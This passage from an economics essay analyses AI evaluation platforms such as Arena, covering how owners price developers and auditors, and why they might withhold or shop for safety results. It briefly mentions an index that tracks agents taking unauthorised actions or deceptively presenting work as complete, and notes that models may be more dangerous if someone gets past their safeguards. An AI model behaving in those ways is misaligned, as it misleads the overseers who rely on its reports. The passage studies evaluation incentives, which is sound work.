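Arena's growth suggests that the move to agents did not destroy demand for crowd comparisons. The Next Web reports that Arena's annualised revenue more than tripled between December 2025 and June 2026, a period that includes Yupp's closure. According to the investment researchers at Sacra, Arena's monthly visitors doubled from 5 million in January to 10 million in June. Most of this growth came before Arena had a product built for agents, since its Agent Mode, which lets users give agents real tasks, was only about a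 month old by June. The growing demand for specialists also doesn't explain why Yupp closed while Arena grew, because Arena competes for the same budgets.

Gupta may still have been right about the future, and Arena's managers evidently saw the same change coming. *Arena Agent Mode Review* reports that Arena launched an agent leaderboard on June 4, 2026, and gives a count of 160,480 agent tasks in one week. A crowd platform could therefore adapt to agents, though adapting might have cost Yupp more than it could expect to earn back.

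Weak network effects better explain why Yupp failed and Arena didn't. Yupp's subsidy attracted users, but those users weren't worth enough to developers. The likely reason is that Arena had started two years earlier and already offered much the same thing. Peitz notes that advertisers pay less to reach people they can also reach elsewhere, because only the additional contact has value. Similarly, a developer that already bought crowd preferences from Arena would pay Yupp only for what Yupp's users added. Arena could also offer developers an audience, since buyers already followed its ranking and a high place on it was worth announcing. Multi-homing allowed Yupp to enter the market, but developers didn't have to pay for two similar services.

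Arena also had longer to solve the start-up problem. It ran for more than two years before selling its first commercial product in September 2025, and by then it already had voters, models and readers. Yupp tried to attract users, establish a ranking and sell data to developers within a year.

### One dominant platform or several

Yupp's closure left Arena with "no direct competitor", according to The Next Web. Scores on a single platform are comparable because every model faces the same kind of users under the same rules. Pooling the votes also makes the scores more precise. If 10,000 votes on a pair of equally popular models were split evenly among five sites, each site's margin of error would be about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 1 point on a single site.

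With only one platform, readers lose a way to detect bias. When two platforms test the same models and one model does far better on one of them, outsiders have a reason to investigate. The explanation may be innocent, such as a different mix of users. A second platform is a weaker check if both depend on the same few developers for income, because they may then share the same bias.

Yupp had also promised a safeguard. It kept a permanent record of evaluations on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger that is very hard to alter. Its lead investor claimed that nobody could "hide the scoreboard". Such a record can show that an owner changed a result after entering it, but not that the owner left a test out.

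The lack of a rival matters more now that Arena also measures safety. Arena's *Product Changelog* records the October 8, 2026 launch of an Alignment Index, which tracks how often agents take unauthorised actions, make false attributions or deceptively present work as complete. Buyers can check a model's place on a chat ranking by trying the model themselves, but they can't easily check for these behaviours that way.

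Several platforms could keep most of the comparability if they ran the same published tests on the same versions of each model. Economists would call these platforms compatible. Compatibility removes the advantage that a platform gets from size alone, so a dominant owner has little reason to offer it. Shared tests would work less well for crowd votes, which depend on who visits each site, but a dominant site could still let outsiders recalculate its rankings from the raw votes. In safety evaluations, a hidden bias could do more harm than a slightly less precise score, so it is reasonable to accept some loss of precision to have a second platform whose results could contradict those of the first.

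## Who pays and who is subsidised

A platform owner with no close rival can set prices with little risk of being undercut. Armstrong's model of a monopoly platform predicts how such an owner would divide its charges between developers and auditors if it cared only about profit.

### Armstrong's price formula

Consider an owner deciding whether to attract one more developer. Serving that developer costs c. The developer's presence makes the platform worth b more to each of its N auditors, so the owner can raise the auditors' price by b without losing any of them, and collects an extra b × N. But every developer pays the same price, so the owner has to lower it for all the developers it already has. Call the revenue lost this way m. The owner stops adding developers when a new one's fee plus b × N only just covers c + m, which gives

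price to developers = c − b × N + m

The last term is the market-power mark-up. It is large when developers respond little to price, because the owner then has to cut the price a lot to attract one more developer. The same formula sets the price to auditors at the cost of serving an auditor, minus the benefit an extra auditor brings to all the developers, plus a mark-up. If that benefit exceeds the cost plus the mark-up, the price is negative and the owner pays auditors to take part.

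This derivation assumes that the owner can attract the numbers it wants on both sides, which a new platform often can't. *A Price Theory of Multi-Sided Platforms* (Weyl, 2009) describes a way around this called an insulating tariff, a price that adjusts to the turnout on the other side. A developer might pay a small basic fee plus a charge for each auditor who joins. The developer then pays little if few auditors join, so it has no reason to wait and see how many do.

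### A worked example

Suppose it costs the owner nothing to serve anyone, and that

developers = 10 + 0.8 × auditors − price to developers

auditors = 2 + 0.2 × developers − price to auditors

Each auditor is worth 0.8 to a developer, and each developer is worth 0.2 to an auditor. Write D for the number of developers and A for the number of auditors. Rearranging the equations gives the prices that attract those numbers, and multiplying each price by the number who pay it gives the owner's profit:

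profit = 10D + 2A + DA − D² − A²

Profit is highest when adding a developer or an auditor would not increase it, which requires 2D = 10 + A and 2A = 2 + D. These give about 7.3 developers and 4.7 auditors. The owner charges each developer 6.4 and pays each auditor 1.2, so it collects about 46.9, pays out 5.6 and keeps 41.3.

The formula gives the same prices. Lowering the developer price by 1 attracts one more developer, so the mark-up on developers equals their number, 7.3. An extra developer is worth 0.2 to each of 4.7 auditors, or 0.9 in total, so the developer price is 7.3 − 0.9 = 6.4. The mark-up on auditors is 4.7, but an extra auditor is worth 0.8 to each of 7.3 developers, or 5.9 in total, so the auditor price is 4.7 − 5.9 = −1.2. The owner pays auditors because it can recover more than the payment from developers.

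Now suppose that developers dislike auditors, perhaps because they expect damaging reports, while auditors badly want access to the models. Each auditor reduces a developer's payoff by 0.4, and each developer raises an auditor's payoff by 1.0.

| | Price to developers | Price to auditors | Developers | Auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group affects the other | 5.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Developers want auditors | 6.4 | −1.2 | 7.3 | 4.7 |
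| Developers dislike auditors | 3.1 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 2.7 |

Auditors now pay more than developers. Most of the change in the auditors' price comes from developers' dislike of them. An extra auditor used to let the owner charge developers more but now forces it to charge them less, so the owner charges auditors for the lost revenue. Developers get a discount because their presence is now what auditors will pay for. The discount isn't strictly a subsidy, since the developers' price of 3.1 is still above the cost of zero. But if each developer were worth 1.5 to an auditor instead of 1.0, the owner would pay developers about 0.1 each to join.

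Instead of charging auditors a fee, a platform might ask them to work for free or accept restrictions on what they can publish. The example suggests that the owner of a ranking that developers are eager to appear on can charge them and reward its testers, while the owner of a platform for unwelcome safety tests will be tempted to charge the auditors and give developers a discount. A law requiring every developer to submit to an audit would weaken that temptation, because the owner would no longer need a discount to attract developers.

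### What a planner would charge

Economists judge a monopolist's prices against those of a social planner, an imaginary authority that maximises the combined gains of the users and the owner. The planner drops the mark-up and so charges c − b × N, which is below cost whenever an extra member of one group benefits the other.

When developers want auditors, the example has no best price for a planner, because the two effects add up to 1 and total benefit keeps rising as both groups grow. On a real platform, crowding would stop this rise. When developers dislike auditors, the planner's prices are easy to calculate. The table also shows an owner that serves its users as well as it can while breaking even, as a nonprofit might.

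| Owner's aim | Price to developers | Price to auditors | Developers | Auditors | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | 3.1 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 2.7 | 53 |
| Break even | −3.9 | 6.3 | 11.1 | 6.8 | 85 |
| Highest total benefit | −12.5 | 7.0 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 100 |

The planner loses about 131, which somebody outside the platform would have to cover. Weyl shows that the break-even owner's pricing rule is a weighted average of the planner's and the monopolist's. Here the break-even owner adds only about 27% of the usual mark-up and achieves most of the planner's gain without outside money.

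The monopoly platform attracts too few developers and too few auditors. *Pricing and investment by a two-sided monopoly platform* (Moraga-González, Motchenkova and Hoàng, 2026) proves that, in Armstrong's model, a monopolist attracts too few users on both sides and sets at least one price too high. Both prices are too high if each group gains from the other and an interaction costs the platform nothing. The example doesn't meet that condition because developers lose from each auditor, and the monopolist charges auditors 5.1, less than the planner's 7.0. Outside Armstrong's assumptions, both monopoly prices can be lower than the planner's, as an example in Tan's *Pricing distortions in multi-sided platforms* shows.

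Moraga-González and colleagues also find that the monopolist spends too little on making interactions more valuable, for instance through better matching. The benefit of such spending depends on how many interactions take place, and a monopoly platform hosts too few. An evaluation platform might similarly neglect tools that help auditors test a model more thoroughly.

Armstrong's model assumes that all developers value an extra auditor equally. Weyl points out that when they don't, a platform owner who charges everyone the same price considers only marginal users, those on the point of leaving. Suppose eight committed developers each value an extra auditor at 3, and two undecided developers each value one at 1. The auditor is worth 26 in total, but the owner can raise the price by only 1 without losing the undecided developers, so it can collect at most 10 more. If the auditor costs 15 to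 attract, the owner won't do it.

The neglect can also go in the opposite direction. Weyl imagines a newspaper whose loyal readers hate advertisements more than its casual readers do. The paper prints more advertisements than its readers as a whole would like, because the loyal readers will stay anyway. On an evaluation platform, the developers closest to leaving may be careless ones who fear a strict auditor. An owner trying to keep them would choose more lenient auditors than the careful developers want.

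Weyl's formula is easy to misread because it compares the planner's and the monopolist's rules at the same number of users. Tan and Wright (2018), in a comment also called *A Price Theory of Multi-sided Platforms*, objected that it explains the incentive to move a price but not the final gap between the two prices. Weyl (2018), in a reply with the same title, agreed and regretted the confusing labels. In the example, with 5.8 developers on the platform, the planner's rule would charge auditors 2.3, so the monopolist's 5.1 looks too high. But the planner would also bring in 17.5 developers, each of whom dislikes auditors, and would then charge auditors 7.0, more than the monopolist does.

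### What Arena charges

Arena lets the public use competing models and read its rankings for free. In September 2025 the company, then named LMArena, began selling AI Evaluations, a service for developers and other companies. The service offered detailed analysis of users' feedback, samples of the underlying data so that customers could check the analysis, and guaranteed delivery times. The company said it would evaluate every publicly released model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest", and also apply that method to models awaiting release. It promised flexible pricing for nonprofits and for models with downloadable weights.

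A developer buys a private campaign rather than a place on the public ranking. According to Sacra, developers can test versions of a model on Arena's users before choosing which to release. Customers pay based on how many comparisons, votes and prompts they use.

In June 2026 Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months* that the company's annualised revenue, a recent period's income scaled up to a year, had passed $100 million. Sacra puts the figure at $30 million within four months of the launch. Angelopoulos told users that their votes were helping to "sustain a free and independent platform". In October the company raised $200 million from investors at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026), up from $1.7 billion in January.

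The pattern fits the version of the example in which developers want auditors. Arena's voters do the auditors' work, and Arena subsidises their use of the models. Sacra notes that Arena pays other companies for access to their models and pays to run chats, image generators and agents. It limits the use of the most expensive features. Because Arena buys access to models, developers can be its suppliers as well as its customers.

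Arena also asks little of users in return for the subsidy. By June 2026 it had hosted more than 700 million conversations but collected only 82 million votes, so it gave away between eight and nine conversations for each vote. Votes are still cheap compared with hiring specialist graders. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* reports that Mercor, which supplies such graders, charges AI developers between $60 and $200 an hour for people such as doctors and lawyers. Even at $60 an hour, a five-minute comparison costs $5. A doctor's judgment of a medical answer is worth more than a casual visitor's, but the visitor's judgment is good enough for many everyday questions.

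In the example, the owner pays auditors, whereas Arena gives its users free access to models but doesn't pay them. Peitz notes that negative prices, meaning payments to users, are sometimes infeasible. Cash would attract people who click at random, or software that votes automatically. Free access mostly attracts people who want to use the models, and developers want to know those people's preferences.

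Peitz adds that the usual reasoning only works if each group can see the other's price. If auditors can't see what developers pay, raising the developers' price won't immediately put auditors off, and the owner may raise it so far that it hurts its own business. This matters little on Arena, where visitors can see which models are available. It would matter more on a platform for unreleased models, where auditors may have to commit their time before they know which developers have joined. The owner of such a platform could gain by publishing its prices.

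Readers also pay nothing, which is the price the theory predicts and the planner would choose. One more reader costs almost nothing to serve and makes a high ranking slightly more valuable to developers.

### How bug-bounty and red-teaming sites charge

Bug-bounty sites usually let researchers join free and charge the companies whose products they attack. The companies also fund the rewards. Red-teaming contests work in much the same way, with sponsors funding the prize pool and entrants paying no fee. As on Arena, the side that wants testing pays, but here some of the money goes to the testers.

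Free entry doesn't mean that testers profit. When 16 researchers compete for the $10,000 reward in the earlier bounty example, their combined search costs nearly equal the reward, and most of them receive no payment.

How a site charges companies also affects what it has reason to encourage. If it adds a 20% commission to each reward, for example, it earns $2,000 on a $10,000 reward and nothing from a search that fails, so it gains by recruiting people who find serious problems. If it charges a fixed annual subscription, it earns the same whatever they find and gains mainly by persuading the company to renew. Arena's charges rise with the amount of testing, whether the model does well or badly.

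A commission looks like the best of these for safety, but it gives the site no income when a model withstands a thorough attack, because no rewards are paid. A well-documented failure to break the model may still be what readers need to know. A fee for carrying out an agreed amount of testing would pay for that result too.

### The public benefit missing from the formula

In all these calculations, even the planner considers only the people on the platform. Weyl explicitly assumes that external effects fall only on users who take part, and notes that economists can easily relax this assumption. An analysis of safety testing has to drop it, because much of the benefit reaches people who never use the platform.

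In the earlier case where developers dislike auditors, the planner charged auditors 7.0 because each one made the platform less attractive to developers. If each auditor's work also benefits the public, the planner's charge falls as that benefit rises, and once the benefit exceeds 11.2 per auditor, the planner pays auditors instead. The monopolist's price stays at 5.1 however large the public benefit is, because the owner receives none of it.

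A government or a charity could pay the platform's owner to attract more auditors. Suppose developers want auditors, and each auditor's work is worth 3 to the public. Without funding, the owner attracts 4.7 auditors. If a funder pays the owner 3 per auditor, the owner raises auditors' pay from 1.2 to 3.0 and attracts 6.7. But the funder spends 20 to get two more auditors, and the owner's profit rises by 17. The funder could get the same number of auditors for 6 by paying only for those beyond the original 4.7, if it could work out how many would have come anyway.

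The funder also has to choose carefully what it pays for. The public benefits from what auditors find and what readers or regulators learn of it, so paying for each auditor who signs up could attract many auditors but produce very few useful reports. Paying for each completed test with a published result would tie funding more closely to the public benefit, though it might encourage many easy tests instead of a few hard ones.

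Capping the developers' price is a poor substitute. If a regulator limits it to 4 in the same example, the number of developers rises from 7.3 to 9.0, but the owner stops paying auditors and their number falls from 4.7 to 3.8. Moraga-González and colleagues study a similar cap on the commission that app developers pay to app stores. They find that the platform responds by changing its other prices, and that users can end up better or worse off. The cap may also lead the platform to invest less. On an evaluation platform, a cap that helped developers could leave the public with less testing.

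### Which side the owner depends on

An owner needs both groups, including the one it subsidises. Suppose one participant leaves for good and the owner adjusts its prices as well as it can. When developers want auditors, losing an auditor reduces the owner's profit by 4.3, even though it was paying that auditor, and losing a developer reduces it by 7.0. When developers dislike auditors and pay the lower price, losing an auditor reduces profit by 2.5 and losing a developer by 5.5. Losing a developer costs more in both cases partly because the example gives developers greater demand for the platform, which seems realistic for a business that sells testing.

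The two sides are far more unequal on Arena. Annualised revenue of $100 million spread over 10 million monthly visitors is about 83 cents per visitor a month, so losing one visitor would barely affect revenue. Sacra infers from the speed of Arena's early growth that its revenue came from a small number of big customers, mainly frontier developers and large companies. If one developer supplied 15% of annualised revenue, its departure would cost Arena $15 million a year.

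Such a customer can also leave gradually, cutting its spending by running fewer campaigns. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Angelopoulos acknowledged that the income depends on consumption and, unlike subscription income, doesn't recur automatically. Sacra also warns that frontier developers could replace some of Arena's work with their own data and automated judges.

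Arena would have nothing to sell if millions of voters left together, but they have no easy way to coordinate, and many come for free access to good models. They would probably leave if the models got worse or the site became tiresome to use. They have much less reason to leave over a misleading ranking, which they may never learn about. The subsidised side therefore puts pressure on Arena to keep the service attractive, but relatively little pressure to keep the results honest.

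So the owner comes to depend mainly on the developers whose models it ranks. It needs to keep buyers' trust, but that only guards against bias buyers can detect. The owner would depend less on developers if more of its money came from companies choosing which models to use. This would help because inflated scores benefit developers at the expense of these buyers. Arena already sells to such companies, and its routing service, Max, which picks a model for each request, could bring in more of them. But with routing, Arena would also earn money from steering customers towards particular models.

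## Why an owner might withhold results

An owner who depends on developers for income has a motive to withhold their bad results. Whether withholding a result benefits the owner depends on what readers conclude when it is missing and on what the owner would lose if readers found out.

### Forms of reporting bias

Reporting bias is a systematic difference between the results a platform publishes and all the results that testers obtained or could have obtained. The definition includes results that testers could have obtained because an owner can avoid a bad score by never running the test.

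An owner measuring how readily AI models help with cyberattacks can choose tests that most models pass. It can admit only the models it expects to do well, or only versions with every safeguard switched on. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, counts testing only safeguarded versions as selective disclosure, because the models may prove more dangerous than they look if someone gets past the safeguards. After testing, the owner can leave out a bad score, or delay publishing it until the developer has replaced the model and few people care. Even if the owner publishes everything, it can mislead readers by putting an average on the front page and the failures in an appendix.

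Developers and auditors can cause the same gaps. A developer may submit only its best model, and an auditor may write up only the attacks that worked. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language-model evaluation, warns that neither academic papers on attacks nor developers' safety reports provide an unbiased count. Developers may emphasise the defences they tested and omit attacks they never ran, which makes models look safer, whereas the attack papers make them look less safe.

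Results can be missing even when no owner has chosen to withhold them. Outsiders can examine a downloadable model more thoroughly than one they can only query, so they may find more flaws in it even if it is no less safe. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which draws on a shared collection of published results, acknowledges that the results missing from the collection probably differ systematically from those in it.

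Chance also produces errors, but they go in both directions unless somebody selects among the results. A model that passes a noisy test half the time has a 7 in 8 chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A developer that reports only its best attempt causes bias, and the owner is partly responsible if it gives only its largest customers three attempts. An outsider would have to compare the results the owner received with those it published to isolate the owner's part, but readers normally see only the published ones.

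### The unravelling argument

Two economists argued in 1981 that sellers gain nothing by hiding bad news. One of them, Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller can't lie but can be vague. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers conclude the box contains exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller doesn't label the box, they conclude it is empty.

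The same reasoning applies to safety scores. Suppose readers know that an owner has tested every model, and that the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the owner published nothing, readers would value every model at 0.5, so developers whose models scored above 0.5 would want their scores published. The models without a published score would then average 0.25, so developers above 0.25 would want theirs published too. The remaining models would average 0.125, and so on until only the worst model had nothing to gain from publication. Economists call this unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* shows the same steps with students deciding whether to reveal their grades.

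Grossman's argument doesn't depend on competition or on buyers having dealt with the seller before. If it held for AI evaluation, even a dominant platform would publish its results without a rule requiring it to. But the argument rests on several premises, most of which are doubtful here.

Readers must be able to check published claims at almost no cost. Grossman contrasts the claim that a box holds ten oranges, which anyone can check by counting, with a doctor's claim to be the world's best at treating ulcers, which a patient can't verify. "The model is safe" is like the doctor's claim, while "The model refused 940 of these 1,000 requests" is like the claim about the oranges, provided that someone else can run the requests.

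Unravelling also requires that developers lose nothing by publishing. They do lose something if the details of an attack would help criminals or reveal a trade secret. Smith shows that even a small loss stops the unravelling. If scores are evenly spread and publishing harms a developer as much as losing 0.1 points, developers will hide every score below 0.2. A developer at 0.15 would gain only 0.05 by revealing its score, because readers assume that hidden scores average 0.1. Some results may therefore be missing because publishing them would harm the developer.

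Readers must assume the worst about withheld results, which Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls extreme scepticism, but real people often don't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which some participants could disclose information and others had to guess what it was. Participants with bad news tended to withhold it, and many guessers were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they received repeated feedback on their mistakes. Readers of safety results rarely get such feedback, since they may never learn what an owner left out.

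Readers also need enough time to take in all the results. In a variation of Milgrom's model, a salesman knows many facts about a product but the buyer can absorb only a few, so the salesman presents the most favourable ones. A sceptical buyer assumes that the other facts are no better than the worst one presented. An owner that runs 40 tests could likewise show only its five best results, and a careful reader would have to assume that none of the other 35 scored higher than the weakest of the five.

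The last premise is that readers know the information exists. Milgrom acknowledged that in his main model a buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested dropping this assumption but did not pursue the idea.

### When readers don't know that a test took place

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold news that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. One of his answers was that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. The same doubt protects an evaluation platform that withholds a score, because outsiders can't tell whether the model failed the test or never took it.

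Let q be the chance that the owner tested a given model, and suppose the owner hides scores below t. A share 1 − q of all models did not take the test, and they would have averaged 0.5. A further share q × t took it and did badly, with an average of t/2. Readers who see no score will therefore value a model at

[0.5 × (1 − q) + (t/2) × qt] / [(1 − q) + qt]

The owner gains by hiding a score only if the score is below this value, so the value must equal t. Solving the equation gives t = r/(1 + r), where r = √(1 − q).

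| Chance that a test took place (q) | The owner hides scores below (t) | Share of models without a score that took the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

With 100 models and q at 0.5, the owner tests 50 and hides about 21 results. Readers value every model without a score at 0.41. The hidden models average 0.21, so readers value them at about twice their true average and undervalue the untested models. Readers are right on average, which might satisfy an investor who buys many shares but is little use to a regulator trying to find the 21 models whose low scores were hidden.

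Withholding falls surprisingly slowly as readers come to expect testing in general. Even when they are 99% sure that a test took place, the owner can profitably hide about one result in eleven. Readers would have to be about 99.99% sure for that share to fall below one in a hundred.

A test registry, a public record that a test has begun, works better because it removes doubt about whether a particular model was tested. If the registry lists a test and no result follows, readers can assume the result was bad, and the unravelling argument applies again. An incomplete registry would still help. Suppose the owner tests 50 of 100 models as before but registers 45 of those tests in advance, and so publishes those 45 results. Only five of the other 55 models were tested, so readers have little reason to suspect that a missing result is a hidden one. The owner can therefore hide scores below 0.49,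 but that means hiding two or three results instead of 21.

This only works if the owner registers a test before learning anything about the result. An owner that runs an informal trial first and registers only the models that do well can keep the bad results off the record. The rules would therefore have to cover informal trials too.

A registry could also discourage testing. *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1985 result by Matthews and Postlewaite about sellers who don't yet know their product's quality. These sellers take a test and reveal the result if disclosure is voluntary, but avoid the test if disclosure is compulsory. The paper explains that a seller in this position gains nothing on average from testing, so if buyers can see that it hasn't tested, it saves the fee and sells at the average price. A registry would let buyers see whether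 a seller has tested. The danger is smaller for frontier models because their developers have usually run their own tests, so readers can suspect that a developer that avoids outside testing already expects a bad result.

### Choosing a test that is easy to pass

An owner or developer can also exploit readers' uncertainty about which test took place. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018) study a seller who privately picks one of several tests. Every test sometimes produces no usable result, so the seller can hide a bad result by claiming that the test didn't work. The owner or developer of an AI model might blame a software crash or a usage limit.

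DeMarzo and colleagues show that the seller will choose the test that justifies the lowest valuation of the product when no result is published. Suppose readers expect test A and value the product at 0.30 if they see no result, but the right value would be only 0.24 if they knew the seller had used test B. The seller can secretly switch to B and publish the result if it is good. If it is bad, the seller publishes nothing, and readers still value the product at 0.30. Once readers expect test B, the seller can no longer gain by secretly switching tests.

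The best test for the seller can be a pass-or-fail test with a low pass mark. If one test in ten produces no result and scores are evenly spread, the pass mark will be the 0.24 from the table. A certificate then shows only that the model isn't in roughly the worst quarter. DeMarzo and colleagues find that a regulator could make the results more informative by raising the standard, because a weak model that just passes would no longer get the same certificate as excellent ones. Publishing every result wouldn't solve this problem if the evaluation platform's owner had chosen the test to suit its customers.

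### How much a monopoly certifier reveals

So far we have assumed that the owner acts for the developers. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, considers a certifier that acts in its own interest. It charges sellers and decides in advance how much to tell buyers. Lizzeri finds that a monopoly certifier may profit most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimal standard, and that it can still take much of the gain from trade.

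Suppose the value of models to buyers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each developer knows its own model's value. Readers can see which models the owner has tested, and they assume that any other model is worthless. If the owner publishes exact scores and charges developers a fee of 0.5, only those with models worth more than 0.5 will pay. Half the developers pay, so the owner earns an average of 0.25 per developer, and no other fee brings in more.

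Now suppose the owner publishes only the fact that it tested a model. A tested model sells for the average of 0.5 and an untested one for nothing, so every developer will pay a fee just under 0.5. The owner earns nearly twice as much as before, and readers learn nothing. If some models had negative value, the owner could fail those and give all the others the same passing result.

The profit comes from readers' suspicion of untested models, which also drives unravelling. On an AI platform, sceptical readers can therefore push developers into being tested and still learn little from the tests.

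Lizzeri also shows that competition can lead to full disclosure. In the example, the developer of a model worth 0.9 keeps almost nothing after paying the monopolist. If a rival publishes exact scores for a fee of 0.1, that developer can keep 0.8. Once developers of the best models switch to the rival, the monopolist's certificate is worth less, so developers of the next best models switch too.

Competition does less to reveal failures. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) model a market with demanding and lenient certifiers in *Fear of Rejection?*. Sellers may try a demanding certifier first and, if it rejects them, quietly go to a lenient one. No individual seller wants a certifier that announces rejections, so demanding certifiers don't disclose them, however many competitors they have. Farhi and colleagues attribute this secrecy to sellers' freedom to choose their certifier, regardless of who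 pays. Many competing evaluation platforms might therefore publish detailed scores for successful models and still publish nothing about the others.

In this model, if certifiers must announce rejections, some sellers avoid the demanding test and go straight to the lenient one, so buyers no longer learn which of their products would have passed the demanding test. The rule benefits sellers as a group, but buyers may be better or worse off. An evaluation platform could avoid part of this problem if every developer had to take the same demanding test.

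Lizzeri assumes that buyers can see who took the test and that the certifier always discloses the outcome. Haghpanah and colleagues drop both assumptions. In their model, sellers don't initially know their product's quality, and buyers can't distinguish an untested product from one whose seller hid the score. The certifier protects its income by making the test noisy and charging sellers to disclose the score, and it profits even though the information has no social value. A large income is therefore weak evidence that an evaluation platform informs its readers.

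An owner can also have honest reasons for publishing vague grades. *Coarse Grades*, which studies certifiers that want to inform the public, points out that those with pass-or-fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratories, typically keep the exact test results confidential. A developer that expects a mediocre score may agree to a pass-or-fail test but refuse one with a published number, and readers learn more from a pass than from no test. So a broad safety grade like the one from MLCommons isn't by itself evidence of a commercial motive. It matters more whether the pass mark is demanding and whether the owner set it before seeing the scores.

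### The owner's own calculation

When an owner holds one damaging result, its commercial choice is fairly simple. Withholding pays if

fee at risk > chance of discovery × loss from readers' distrust

Suppose a developer pays the platform $2 million and would leave if the owner published a result, while the owner would lose $30 million of business if readers learned that it had hidden the result. With a 5% chance of discovery, hiding the result costs the owner $1.5 million on average, which is less than the $2 million it would lose by publishing. At 10%, the average cost rises to $3 million. Hiding the result is therefore more profitable only if the chance of discovery is below about 7%. Harm to outsiders doesn't enter the calculation unless a court or regulator makes the owner pay for it.

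An owner with many results to hide can have more reason to hide them, because it can lose its readers' trust only once. Suppose losing that trust would cost $30 million, ten developers each pay $2 million, and each has a damaging result that, if hidden, has a separate 10% chance of coming to light. Hiding one result protects $2 million but carries an average loss of $3 million, so it isn't profitable. Hiding all ten protects $20 million, and the 65% chance that at least one comes out brings the average loss to $19.5 million, so it is slightly profitable. It would stop being profitable if a scandal over ten results cost more than about $31 million. Unless the damage grows with the number of omissions, each additional omission adds less risk than the one before.

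An owner who withholds safety results probably has a low chance of being discovered. Buyers can't detect the omission by using the model, and the people who know about it are mostly the owner's staff, the developer and auditors bound by confidentiality. A second platform that tested the same model would make discovery more likely, as would a registry.

### Does reputation keep owners honest?

The usual reply is that owners have too much to lose by withholding results, since a platform that readers distrust has little to sell. Company disclosures offer some evidence for this. Smith notes that managers reveal bad news more often than the standard models predict, and suggests that they may want a reputation for openness or fear being sued. However, investors will see a company's actual earnings within months, while a missing safety result may never surface.

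In *Informational opacity and honest certification*, Pollrich and Wagner (2013) work out when reputation is enough to keep a certifier honest. Their certifier can take a bribe for a false top grade or stay honest and keep collecting fees. Buyers discover a product's true quality after using it, and if they catch the certifier lying, they never trust it again. Let v be the largest bribe a seller would pay, π the certifier's honest profit each year, and δ the value today of a dollar due next year. The future profits the certifier would lose by lying are worth δπ/(1 − δ) today, so it refuses the bribe if δ is at least v/(v + π).

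For a bribe of 10 and a yearly profit of 2, the certifier refuses only if δ is at least 0.83. Its future profits are worth 18 when δ is 0.9, so it refuses, but only 8 when δ is 0.8, so it accepts. A business that may not survive the year has a low δ whatever the interest rate, and Yupp lasted less than ten months. Pollrich and Wagner also find that less precise grades can keep a certifier honest when its future profits are too small to do so under full disclosure, because a bribe buys less if a lower grade still has some value.

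This protection depends heavily on buyers discovering false grades. If they discovered only one false safety grade in ten, the certifier with future profits of 18 would expect to lose 1.8 by taking a bribe of 10. Withholding a true result may be even safer for the owner, who has then published nothing false for anyone to disprove.

Readers must also act on what they discover. Since Arena's voters have little reason to leave over a misleading ranking, pressure on the owner would have to come from buyers. But buyers with no other ranking to consult may keep using one they no longer fully trust.

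A reputation for accuracy can cost an owner money. *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets* shows that this reputation attracts sellers of good products but sometimes repels sellers of weak ones. Beyond a certain point the certifier may lose more business than it gains, so concern for its reputation leads it to provide worse information. Careless developers likewise avoid tough auditors. A second certifier helps discipline the first if each seller uses only one, but it can make the problem worse if sellers collect several certificates. Since frontier developers already use several auditors, a second platform could expose the first one's omissions and still leave both owners with a reason to be lenient.

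## What happens when developers pay for or own the evaluator

A developer that pays an evaluator can influence it by threatening to take its business elsewhere. An owner can control the evaluator directly by choosing its managers, setting its budget and reading its files. Most of the evidence on payment comes from credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. The main agencies use an issuer-pays model, in which the borrower who issues the bond pays for its grade. The evidence on ownership is thinner and comes from a few recent deals in the AI industry.

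### Inflation and shopping

A rater inflates a grade when it publishes a better one than its own analysis supports. An issuer shops when it asks several raters for a grade and publishes only the best. Shopping can mislead investors even if every rater is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) modelled honest raters. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) explains that noisier information in their model gives issuers more opportunity to shop.

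The same arithmetic applies to AI audits. Suppose a model's true safety score is 60 out of 100, and honest auditors measure it with random errors. The table shows the highest score a developer can expect to get, based on how many auditors it asks and the typical size (the standard deviation) of their errors.

| Auditors asked | Best score, errors of about 2 points | Best score, errors of about 10 points |
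|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 61 | 66 |
| 5 | 62 | 72 |
| 10 | 63 | 75 |

If readers knew how many auditors a developer had asked, they could correct for its shopping for a favorable audit, but a developer that shops has no reason to tell them. It must also be able to keep the other reports private, for example through the control over publication that Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly sought from their auditors.

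Competition between raters can make ratings shopping worse. In Bolton and colleagues' model, some investors are sophisticated and others are trusting, meaning that they take grades at face value. If the only rater honestly gives a bond a bad grade, the issuer doesn't publish it, and trusting investors see no grade and stay cautious. If two honest raters disagree, the issuer publishes only the good grade, and trusting investors buy more than they would if they saw both. For a wide range of assumptions, the market therefore works less well with two raters than with one.

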